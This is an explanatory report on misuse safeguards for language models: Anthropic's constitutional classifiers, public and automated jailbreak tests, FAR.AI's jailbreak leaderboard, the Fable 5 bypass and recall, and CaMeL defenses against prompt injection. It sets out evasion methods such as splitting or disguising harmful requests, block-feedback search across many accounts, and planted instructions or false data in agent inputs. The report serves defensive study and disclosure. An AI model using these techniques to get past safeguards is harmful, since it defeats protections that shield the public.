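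The rarity of harmful requests is as much of a problem here as it was for Google's probes. Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, of which ten are harmful, and its classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. That makes

999,990 × 0.0005 ≈ 500

false alarms. Even if the classifier also catches all ten harmful exchanges, only 10 of the 510 it blocks are harmful, or about 2%. For half of the blocked exchanges to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.001%, which is fifty times lower.

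A provider can probably tolerate 500 undeserved refusals in a million exchanges, but it can't close an account or call the police over a single alarm that is wrong 98% of the time. Repeated alarms are much better evidence. If false alarms were random, a harmless customer who sent 100 requests would have about a 5% chance of setting off at least one, but less than one chance in 100 million of setting off five. But Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised false alarms more noticeably on questions about chemistry, so a chemist could set off several in an afternoon of legitimate work.

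A comparison of safeguards has to count both harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused, or a model that refused everything would rank first. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the first. Its scores come from testing closed models through their makers' own services and open-weight models without any classifiers.

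### The first system

Anthropic's January 2025 results come from two different versions of the system, and the best-known figures are split between them.

People attacked a prototype version that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all harmful requests in a subject, and offered up to $15,000 for it. They had two months, a description of how the system was built, and ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively participated. From usage logs, Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. The usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from this range.

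None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the team required full detail, the most successful participant had answers to six questions across all their reports combined. Several of the best-scoring reports did well more because of the grading than because of any weakness in the classifiers. Their answers either earned points through sheer length or addressed a vaguer, more innocent question.

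However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusing so much ordinary use partly explains why the system was hard to break, and it would make the system impractical to sell.

The team traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a bug that let the system send the user up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged the response. A guarantee for this layer therefore has to cover both the classifier and the software that acts on its output.

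The team built the second, more practical version on a smaller model, expanded the list of allowed content and recalibrated the thresholds. They tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The guarded model refused 0.38 percentage points more of Claude.ai's traffic than an unguarded one and needed 23.7% more computing power. The refusal figure is uncertain because the sample of 5,000 conversations contained only about 19 extra refusals. More importantly, the 3,000 hours of human attacks were aimed at the first version, which withstood them, so in January 2025 Anthropic had not yet shown that the practical version could do the same.

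Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because, like OpenAI, they expect a weapon maker to need help many times. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step, independently of the others. For a process with ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because the answers are no longer independent. If it works for the first step, it will probably work for the other nine.

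### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's own account, reports that 339 people got past at least one question and together spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

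For five days nobody got through all eight questions. On the last two days, four participants did. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

Attackers broke the system within a week, but the conditions helped them. An automatic grader showed them whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real weapon maker could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On its commercial service, it could have investigated users who were repeatedly flagged and retrained the classifiers against the attacks that worked.

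The 3,700 hours are the total time spent by everyone who got past the first hurdle, including people who were far from succeeding, so they don't measure how long it takes to break the system. A single skilled attacker might need far less time, and later tests suggest that some did.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports those tests. In 695,000 queries against a first-generation system, paid red-teamers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks, meaning ones that produced harmful answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to discover, according to the red-teamers who found them.

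The system's main weakness was that it judged the request and the answer separately. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a lot of harmless material, or get the model to write its answer in disguised terms. A disguised answer may look harmless to a classifier that isn't given the request explaining the disguise.

Cunningham and colleagues fixed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It cut the rate of high-risk jailbreaks by about half but needed 50% more computing power than the old pair of classifiers. They then looked for ways to avoid running it on every exchange.

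The final system works in two stages. A linear probe reads Claude's activations during every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, the system passes the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The system blocks the exchange if the combined score is too high. The probe can raise many false alarms because an alarm only triggers a second look. It passed on about 5.5% of real traffic, and the whole system refused 0.05%. Combining the probe with the classifier also improves accuracy, because their mistakes tend to overlap less than those of two classifiers.

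Training the probe raised a problem that the output classifier had shared. The label says whether an exchange as a whole is harmful, but a harmful exchange may begin with several hundred harmless tokens. If every token counted equally, the training would teach the probe to be suspicious of ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave each position t a weight in the training loss of

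w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ)

where z̄_t is the average score at that position. High-scoring positions therefore count most. In a harmful exchange, the probe needs to give a high score somewhere, and it loses almost nothing for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, any single high score is heavily penalized, which suits a system where one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

The table compares the four systems. Computing cost is relative to the first generation.

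| System | Computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier and nearly 30 times less than the first generation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

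Most of the drop in refusals came before the new design. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it published in 2025, but the first-generation system in the table already had a rate of 0.073%. The new design also refuses slightly more than the two systems it was developed from.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. Red-teamers made 198,000 queries to the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreaks. At the first generation's rate, that many queries would have turned up 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average. If discoveries were independent, the chance of finding one or none at that rate would be about 12%, so luck could account for the difference. Expert testers outside the paid program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, with substantial effort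 and the help of automated tools.

### An automated attack

In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported the first fully automated attack known to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack's only feedback was whether the system had blocked each query. Most automated attacks need more information. The search that beat the small injection filters, for example, received a confidence score after every attempt, and other attacks use gradients.

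The institute measured success by the share of specific technical details that appeared in answers to biological misuse questions. Those questions had not been used to develop the attack.

| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
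| Best of 50 attempts per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

Basic extra prompting raised the average score against Anthropic's system to 68%. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that they attacked the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 27, 2025. Anthropic began measuring its final two-stage system on that model's traffic four days later, so they probably attacked an earlier version.

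The $330 covers only the queries. The institute spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people, who would struggle to develop or reproduce such an attack. The attack also targeted only the classifiers, so the team used a simple jailbreak written by a person to get past the model's own refusals. Getting past the refusals was much easier, which suggests that much of the protection comes from the classifiers.

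The most important condition was that the institute's accounts were exempt from bans. The search set off many alarms before it succeeded, and these would probably have gotten an ordinary account suspended. Davies and colleagues conclude that judging one exchange at a time is unlikely to stop this kind of attack, and that providers should also look for suspicious patterns across many queries.

The earlier arithmetic supports them. Although a single alarm is nearly always false, thousands of alarms from one customer are evidence of a real attack. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but that would add to the cost. If half of the 660,000 queries set off an alarm and the provider closes an account after 50 alarms, the attacker would need 6,600 accounts, which would cost far more than the $330 in query fees.

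The institute told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publishing it, and both developed countermeasures. Anthropic's researchers later ran the attack themselves. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reported that the attack got past the latest deployed classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model. The researchers scored each exchange separately, so the result leaves out anything Anthropic does to detect the search itself. But it shows that the classifier still had the weakness three months after the institute published the attack.

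Complicated jailbreaks can make a model perform worse, so an attacker who gets through may receive poor answers. Cunningham and colleagues saw one jailbreak lower Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32%. Zhu and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks and found that the loss shrinks as models improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at full effort, lost 7.7%. The institute's attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases stop relying on jailbreaks to degrade a model's answers.

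### Four developers compared

Most of these figures come from developers testing their own systems with their own methods. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against the flagship models of four companies. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The researchers counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber.

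| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

For attacks on computer systems alone, finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost an estimated $24.

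The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, up to about 0.3% of such attacks could still work, because a 0.3% success rate would produce 1,000 failures in a row about 5% of the time. The bound therefore depends partly on how many attacks FAR.AI ran. More failed attacks would have raised it even if the models had stayed the same.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, calls the results a floor, not "a clean bill of health." The cost estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct. Their automatic graders also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-labeled sample, so the true counts may be higher.

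The study's biggest limitation is that it left out attacks that learn from the target's responses, because these cost too much to run at this scale. The UK AI Security Institute's attack does learn from responses, and its queries cost $330. The $330 and $14,000 figures cover different versions of the models and leave out different expenses, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. But some attackers could clearly spend less than $14,000.

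FAR.AI also tested each company's service as a whole, so we can't tell from its results how much the classifiers contributed and how much refusal training did. However, Timm and colleagues credit the two strongest services' results to more than a year of work on layered defenses that include classifiers.

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt on newer models gets help with chemical weapons. The estimate is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon. One success is much less than a universal jailbreak, but these rates are still a reason to count a customer's failed attempts.

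### Price and patches

Classifiers have made hosted models harder to attack. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time the UK AI Security Institute's testers needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, though they still broke every system they tried.

A price can support a guarantee like Clymer and colleagues' against a novice with less than $30,000, but FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,000 is not enough by itself. The argument would also need evidence about how well novices do without FAR.AI's tools, how soon their accounts would be closed, and how many would keep trying.

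A classifier makes a model harder to break only on the subjects it covers. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A classifier also protects only one company's service. Someone who gives up on Claude Fable 5 can turn to a model that costs $58 to break, so strong classifiers at two companies help public safety less than they help those companies' own guarantees.

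Developers can also repair this layer quickly. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer can generate examples of it, retrain the classifier and install the new version for every customer at once, without changing the main model. Without such upkeep, old attacks keep working. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI study, found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

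Developers also have to decide which reports to deal with first. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to rate jailbreaks much as security teams rate software flaws. The rating would depend on how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

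Patching works best against a specific jailbreak that the developer has seen. The UK AI Security Institute stresses that its attack is a general search procedure, which an attacker can run again on the patched classifier. The provider's best chance of stopping the search is to notice the alarms it triggers and close the attacker's accounts before it finishes.

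## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model under two sets of safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of organizations that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure. They cost the same and differed mainly in their safeguards, so Fable 5's safety depended on its safeguards working.

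### What separated the products

According to Anthropic, the underlying model excels at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. Fable 5's classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to collect the model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the system told the user. Mythos 5 was the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

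Fable 5 can have only a control case for cybersecurity because the dangerous ability is in its weights. The fallback to Opus 4.8 relies partly on inability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The fallback also makes false alarms less disruptive, since a customer with a harmless question still gets an answer from a capable model. This made it easier for Anthropic to make the classifiers sensitive, though they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

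Before the launch, an outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some disguised with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. This tested only a fixed list of known attacks. Outside researchers in a bug bounty provided better evidence, searching for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

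### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, three days after Fable 5 became available. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

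Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government issued the order after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak. That would understandably worry them, because Anthropic had just announced that, without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities to cause serious damage. Somebody had now gotten past those safeguards within days, and officials could not tell from one demonstration how much further the method would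 go.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had given the researchers nothing they could not get elsewhere. In its tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It argued that if every company had to recall a commercial model over a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law.

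The comparison with other models is strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report added little risk, because an attacker gains almost nothing by getting exploit code from Fable 5 if Haiku 4.5 can write the same code. It is weaker evidence that the technique itself adds little risk, since it might have produced more harmful results on a different codebase or in more skilled hands. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and that it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier, so it is unclear whether the comparison or the new classifier persuaded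 it.

Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first. The government approved its return to a set of US organizations on June 26, while Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Much of the protection for Mythos 5 came from knowing who its users were, and a method for bypassing Fable 5's classifiers did not weaken that protection.

### The safety margin

Anthropic called the Amazon technique a borderline case because of how it had set the classifiers. It set them to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

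Suppose every request had a risk score r from 0 to 100, with real harm beginning at H. The classifier blocks everything that looks riskier than a lower threshold B, so the margin is H − B. A jailbreak makes a request look d points safer than it is. The request gets through if

r − d < B, or equivalently r < B + d

Everything that gets through is therefore harmless as long as d is no larger than H − B. If H is 70 and B is 50, a 15-point jailbreak lets through requests with scores up to 65, none of them harmful. Without the margin, the same jailbreak would let through requests with scores up to 85. A 40-point jailbreak would exceed the 20-point margin and let through requests with scores up to 90. The developer could stop it by lowering B to 30, but that would block every harmless request with a score between 30 and 70.

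Real requests don't line up this neatly, especially in cybersecurity, where the same work can be legitimate or criminal. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers are trained to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block |
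| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws | Allow |

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained fits the third row. The exploit demonstration is harder to place because writing exploits belongs in the second row, which covers tasks the classifiers were meant to block. Anthropic's argument that the demonstration was minor depends much more on how easily other models could do the same than on the kind of task it was.

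A wide margin also creates more opportunities for harmless bypasses, because each extra kind of request the classifier blocks is another that someone can get past it and report as a jailbreak. Whether such a report refutes the safety guarantee depends on the guarantee's wording. A bypass that disproves "the classifier blocks requests to find vulnerabilities" may not disprove "users cannot get Mythos-level help with hacking." Anthropic had said at launch that it expected some jailbreaks, but it had not agreed with the government on which ones would justify a recall. As a result, a narrow bypass was enough to take the product offline, even though by Anthropic's account it had caused no harm.

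### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report, and it blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model might give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. That limit on detail matters because someone who made 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

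The 99% figure is for the technique Amazon had already reported, so it is weak evidence of how the new classifier would perform against an adaptive attacker. The broader evidence is that Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak when it restored access, and that Fable 5 held up in FAR.AI's test, published in July.

The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic itself lists as benign. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, which could also find the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found according to Amazon's report, so the new classifier did little to keep those findings from anyone. But it restored the boundary that Anthropic had said it would maintain, and it might stop a more dangerous use of the same technique.

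Fable 5 returned less than three weeks after the directive. Anthropic could repair the product that quickly because it hosted the model and only had to replace a classifier. But hosting the model centrally also meant that a single order could cut off every customer, including those who had never asked about cybersecurity.

### Grading a jailbreak

The dispute was partly about how serious the bypass was, and the industry had no common way to measure that. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating adds up scores on four axes:

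- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have. The top score is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
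- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential scores 0.

The total sets a minimum rating, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for instance, if a narrow jailbreak has uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is.

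Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month would have rated highly, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. The model's behavior is the same in both cases, but attackers now have other ways to find the flaw.

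By this rule, the findings in Amazon's report would probably also rate CJS-0, if Anthropic is right that many weaker models could produce them. Anthropic's own defense rested on the question that begins the scale, so it has an obvious interest in that choice. The question is still sensible, and Clymer and colleagues also count only the harm an assistant adds to what people could do without it. But ratings fall as other companies release stronger models with weaker safeguards. If two companies' models could be jailbroken to give the same dangerous help, each company could cite the other's model as grounds for calling its own jailbreak harmless.

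A common scale would address one complaint from researchers who report jailbreaks. Gleave draws on his experience leading FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. He and his co-authors write that developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act at all. A scale gives both sides terms for arguing about severity, but it doesn't oblige a developer to fix anything. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It also opened a program through which researchers can report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

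The Frontier Model Forum's proposal, which Ferreira reported on November 10, uses similar criteria.

### Fewer blocked questions, and a pause

The biology safeguards had an even wider margin. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked rather than hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, describes how the company then narrowed the blocking by rewriting the classifier's constitution with expert advice and retraining the classifier to match. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, study biology or do clinical work.

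It still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists could not use it for research or drug development. A more accurate classifier may not solve this problem, because the text of a biology request may not show whether the person asking is a scientist or a weapon maker. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and the developers of the blood-pressure drug captopril began by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore plans to give vetted researchers separate access.

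In November, Anthropic decided to pause the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require," a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The pause has no fixed length. The same essay announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's latest model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the training delay was meant to improve security and alignment and did not follow from a specific incident.

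The pause follows from relying so heavily on classifiers for the safety guarantee. Missing one attack in a thousand is more dangerous with a stronger model, because the attacker who gets through receives more capable help. In June, Anthropic had responded to this risk by releasing the model with classifiers that blocked too much. Overblocking can still stop small bypasses, but it offers little protection against a universal jailbreak, so this time the company held the models back.

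## External software: permissions, isolation and account checks

Refusals, probes and classifiers all depend on a neural network judging text correctly, and an attacker can search for text that it misjudges. Ordinary software can enforce a limit without judging the text. For example, an assistant without permission to send email can't send any, however persuasive the request.

Agents need such limits because models still sometimes follow instructions planted in what they read. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a Gray Swan test in which all 13 frontier models followed some injected instructions, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% over 272,000 attacks.

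### A plan made before reading

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. The programmer Simon Willison explains the problem it addresses in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A language model receives the user's instructions and the text of emails or web pages as one stream of tokens, and nobody knows how to make it reliably follow instructions in one part and ignore them in another. CaMeL therefore keeps the untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

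Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Other people may have been able to edit those notes. A privileged model, which sees the request but not the notes, writes a plan as a short program:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
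address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line and calls the tools. When a line requires reading the notes, the interpreter passes them to a quarantined model. This model can't use tools and can only return a value, such as an address.

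If the notes contain a planted instruction to delete the user's files, the quarantined model may try to follow it but has no way to delete anything. The privileged model never receives the instruction, and the plan contains no line that deletes files. The attacker can only affect the values of "name" and "address."

That is still enough to steal the document, because the attacker could substitute their own address. Willison had proposed the two-model design in 2023, and credits the CaMeL paper with finding this flaw in it. CaMeL's remedy is to attach tags to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. If the program computes z from x and y, then

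sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

so the address carries the notes' tag. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy for sending email might allow any recipient the user already trusts and require the user's approval for anyone else. If the notes give Bob's usual address, the email goes out. If an attacker has replaced it, the assistant stops and asks about the unfamiliar address.

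### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's central guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means the agent can only follow a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. CaMeL also enforces its policies on every tool call. Both properties hold whatever the planted text contains, provided the interpreter works correctly and the user's request is trustworthy.

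Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. If the plan is to book a hotel when its rating is above 4, a false rating can trigger the booking. CaMeL also doesn't ensure that any value is true, so a summary can be wrong. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. A planted calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change what the email says. In the example with the notes, Bob could receive the wrong document if the policy lets him read it.

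If a policy's author forgets to forbid an action, the software will allow it. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) points out that simple connection rules can block unapproved destinations but can't stop an agent from oversharing with an approved one. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Asking the user about every doubtful case doesn't solve these problems, because people who see too many approval requests start agreeing to all of them.

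CaMeL's policies also look at one tool call at a time. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example of a rule that CaMeL can't naturally express, which is that an agent must eventually close every incident ticket it opens. Their extension converts the plan into a diagram of all the states it could pass through, and a standard verification program checks the rules against the diagram before the agent does anything. One such rule is

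always (send_money ⇒ not (recipient tainted or amount tainted))

where "tainted" means that the value came from an untrusted source. If a plan fails, the privileged model gets a description of the failure and tries again. The diagram simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

### Gaps in the software

The guarantee also depends on the tags being correct. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions, for example by making part of a message look like a separate, trusted field. Against an agent using GPT-5.2 with no added defense, planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time and false data succeeded 49.1% of the time. CaMeL's normal mode let 23.1% of the false-data attacks through because a bug dropped the tags when the quarantined model extracted a value. Its strict mode, which also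 tracks how data influences the plan's branches, stopped all of them.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes subtler gaps in CaMeL, which updates a value's tags when the program changes the value. A program might leave a value unchanged because a bank balance is high, and the value would then reveal something about the balance without being tagged as secret. Exploiting this would be difficult because an attacker doesn't write the program, but the tracking is still incomplete. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents, with machine-checked proofs about how data can flow through any program written in it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its policies turned off. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against their agent, so the proofs evidently don't rule out everything the benchmark counts as a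 successful attack.

Agents that are each secure alone may be insecure when combined. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one CaMeL agent retrieved text containing a planted instruction from a database, and a coordinating agent included it in a request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted the whole request and sent private data to an outside address. The researchers' fix passes untrusted values between agents through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, average attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with the separate channel added. The test used fixed attacks, which never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defense. The argument that planted text can't enter the trusted channel is therefore better evidence for the fix than the 0.0% result.

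### The price in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL only modestly reduced the number of tasks completed in earlier AgentDojo tests. Later tests found much larger losses. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against injections that a language model kept rewriting based on which ones worked. With CaMeL, at most 1.8% of these attacks succeeded on any of five models. The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks agents completed when there was no attack. The first three rows come from 57 tasks in *AutoDojo*, and the last from 96 tasks in the study of false-data attacks, with CaMeL in strict mode.

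| Model | Completed without CaMeL | Completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.5% | 36.5% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) found a similar pattern with an adapted version of CaMeL, which stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks.

For some models, this is a large drawback relative to the small measured benefit. With no defense, the adaptive attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only about 2% of the time. But that rate could rise if somebody finds a better attack, whereas CaMeL keeps planted text out of its plan however the attack is worded.

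Part of the loss comes from planning before reading. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a separate benchmark of professional tasks, where it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. Policies can cause a larger loss, and a stronger model's better planning can't recover a task that the policy forbids. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL with Claude Opus 4.7 completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with policies off and 5 with them on. With GPT-5.4, it completed 17 with policies off and 5 with them on.

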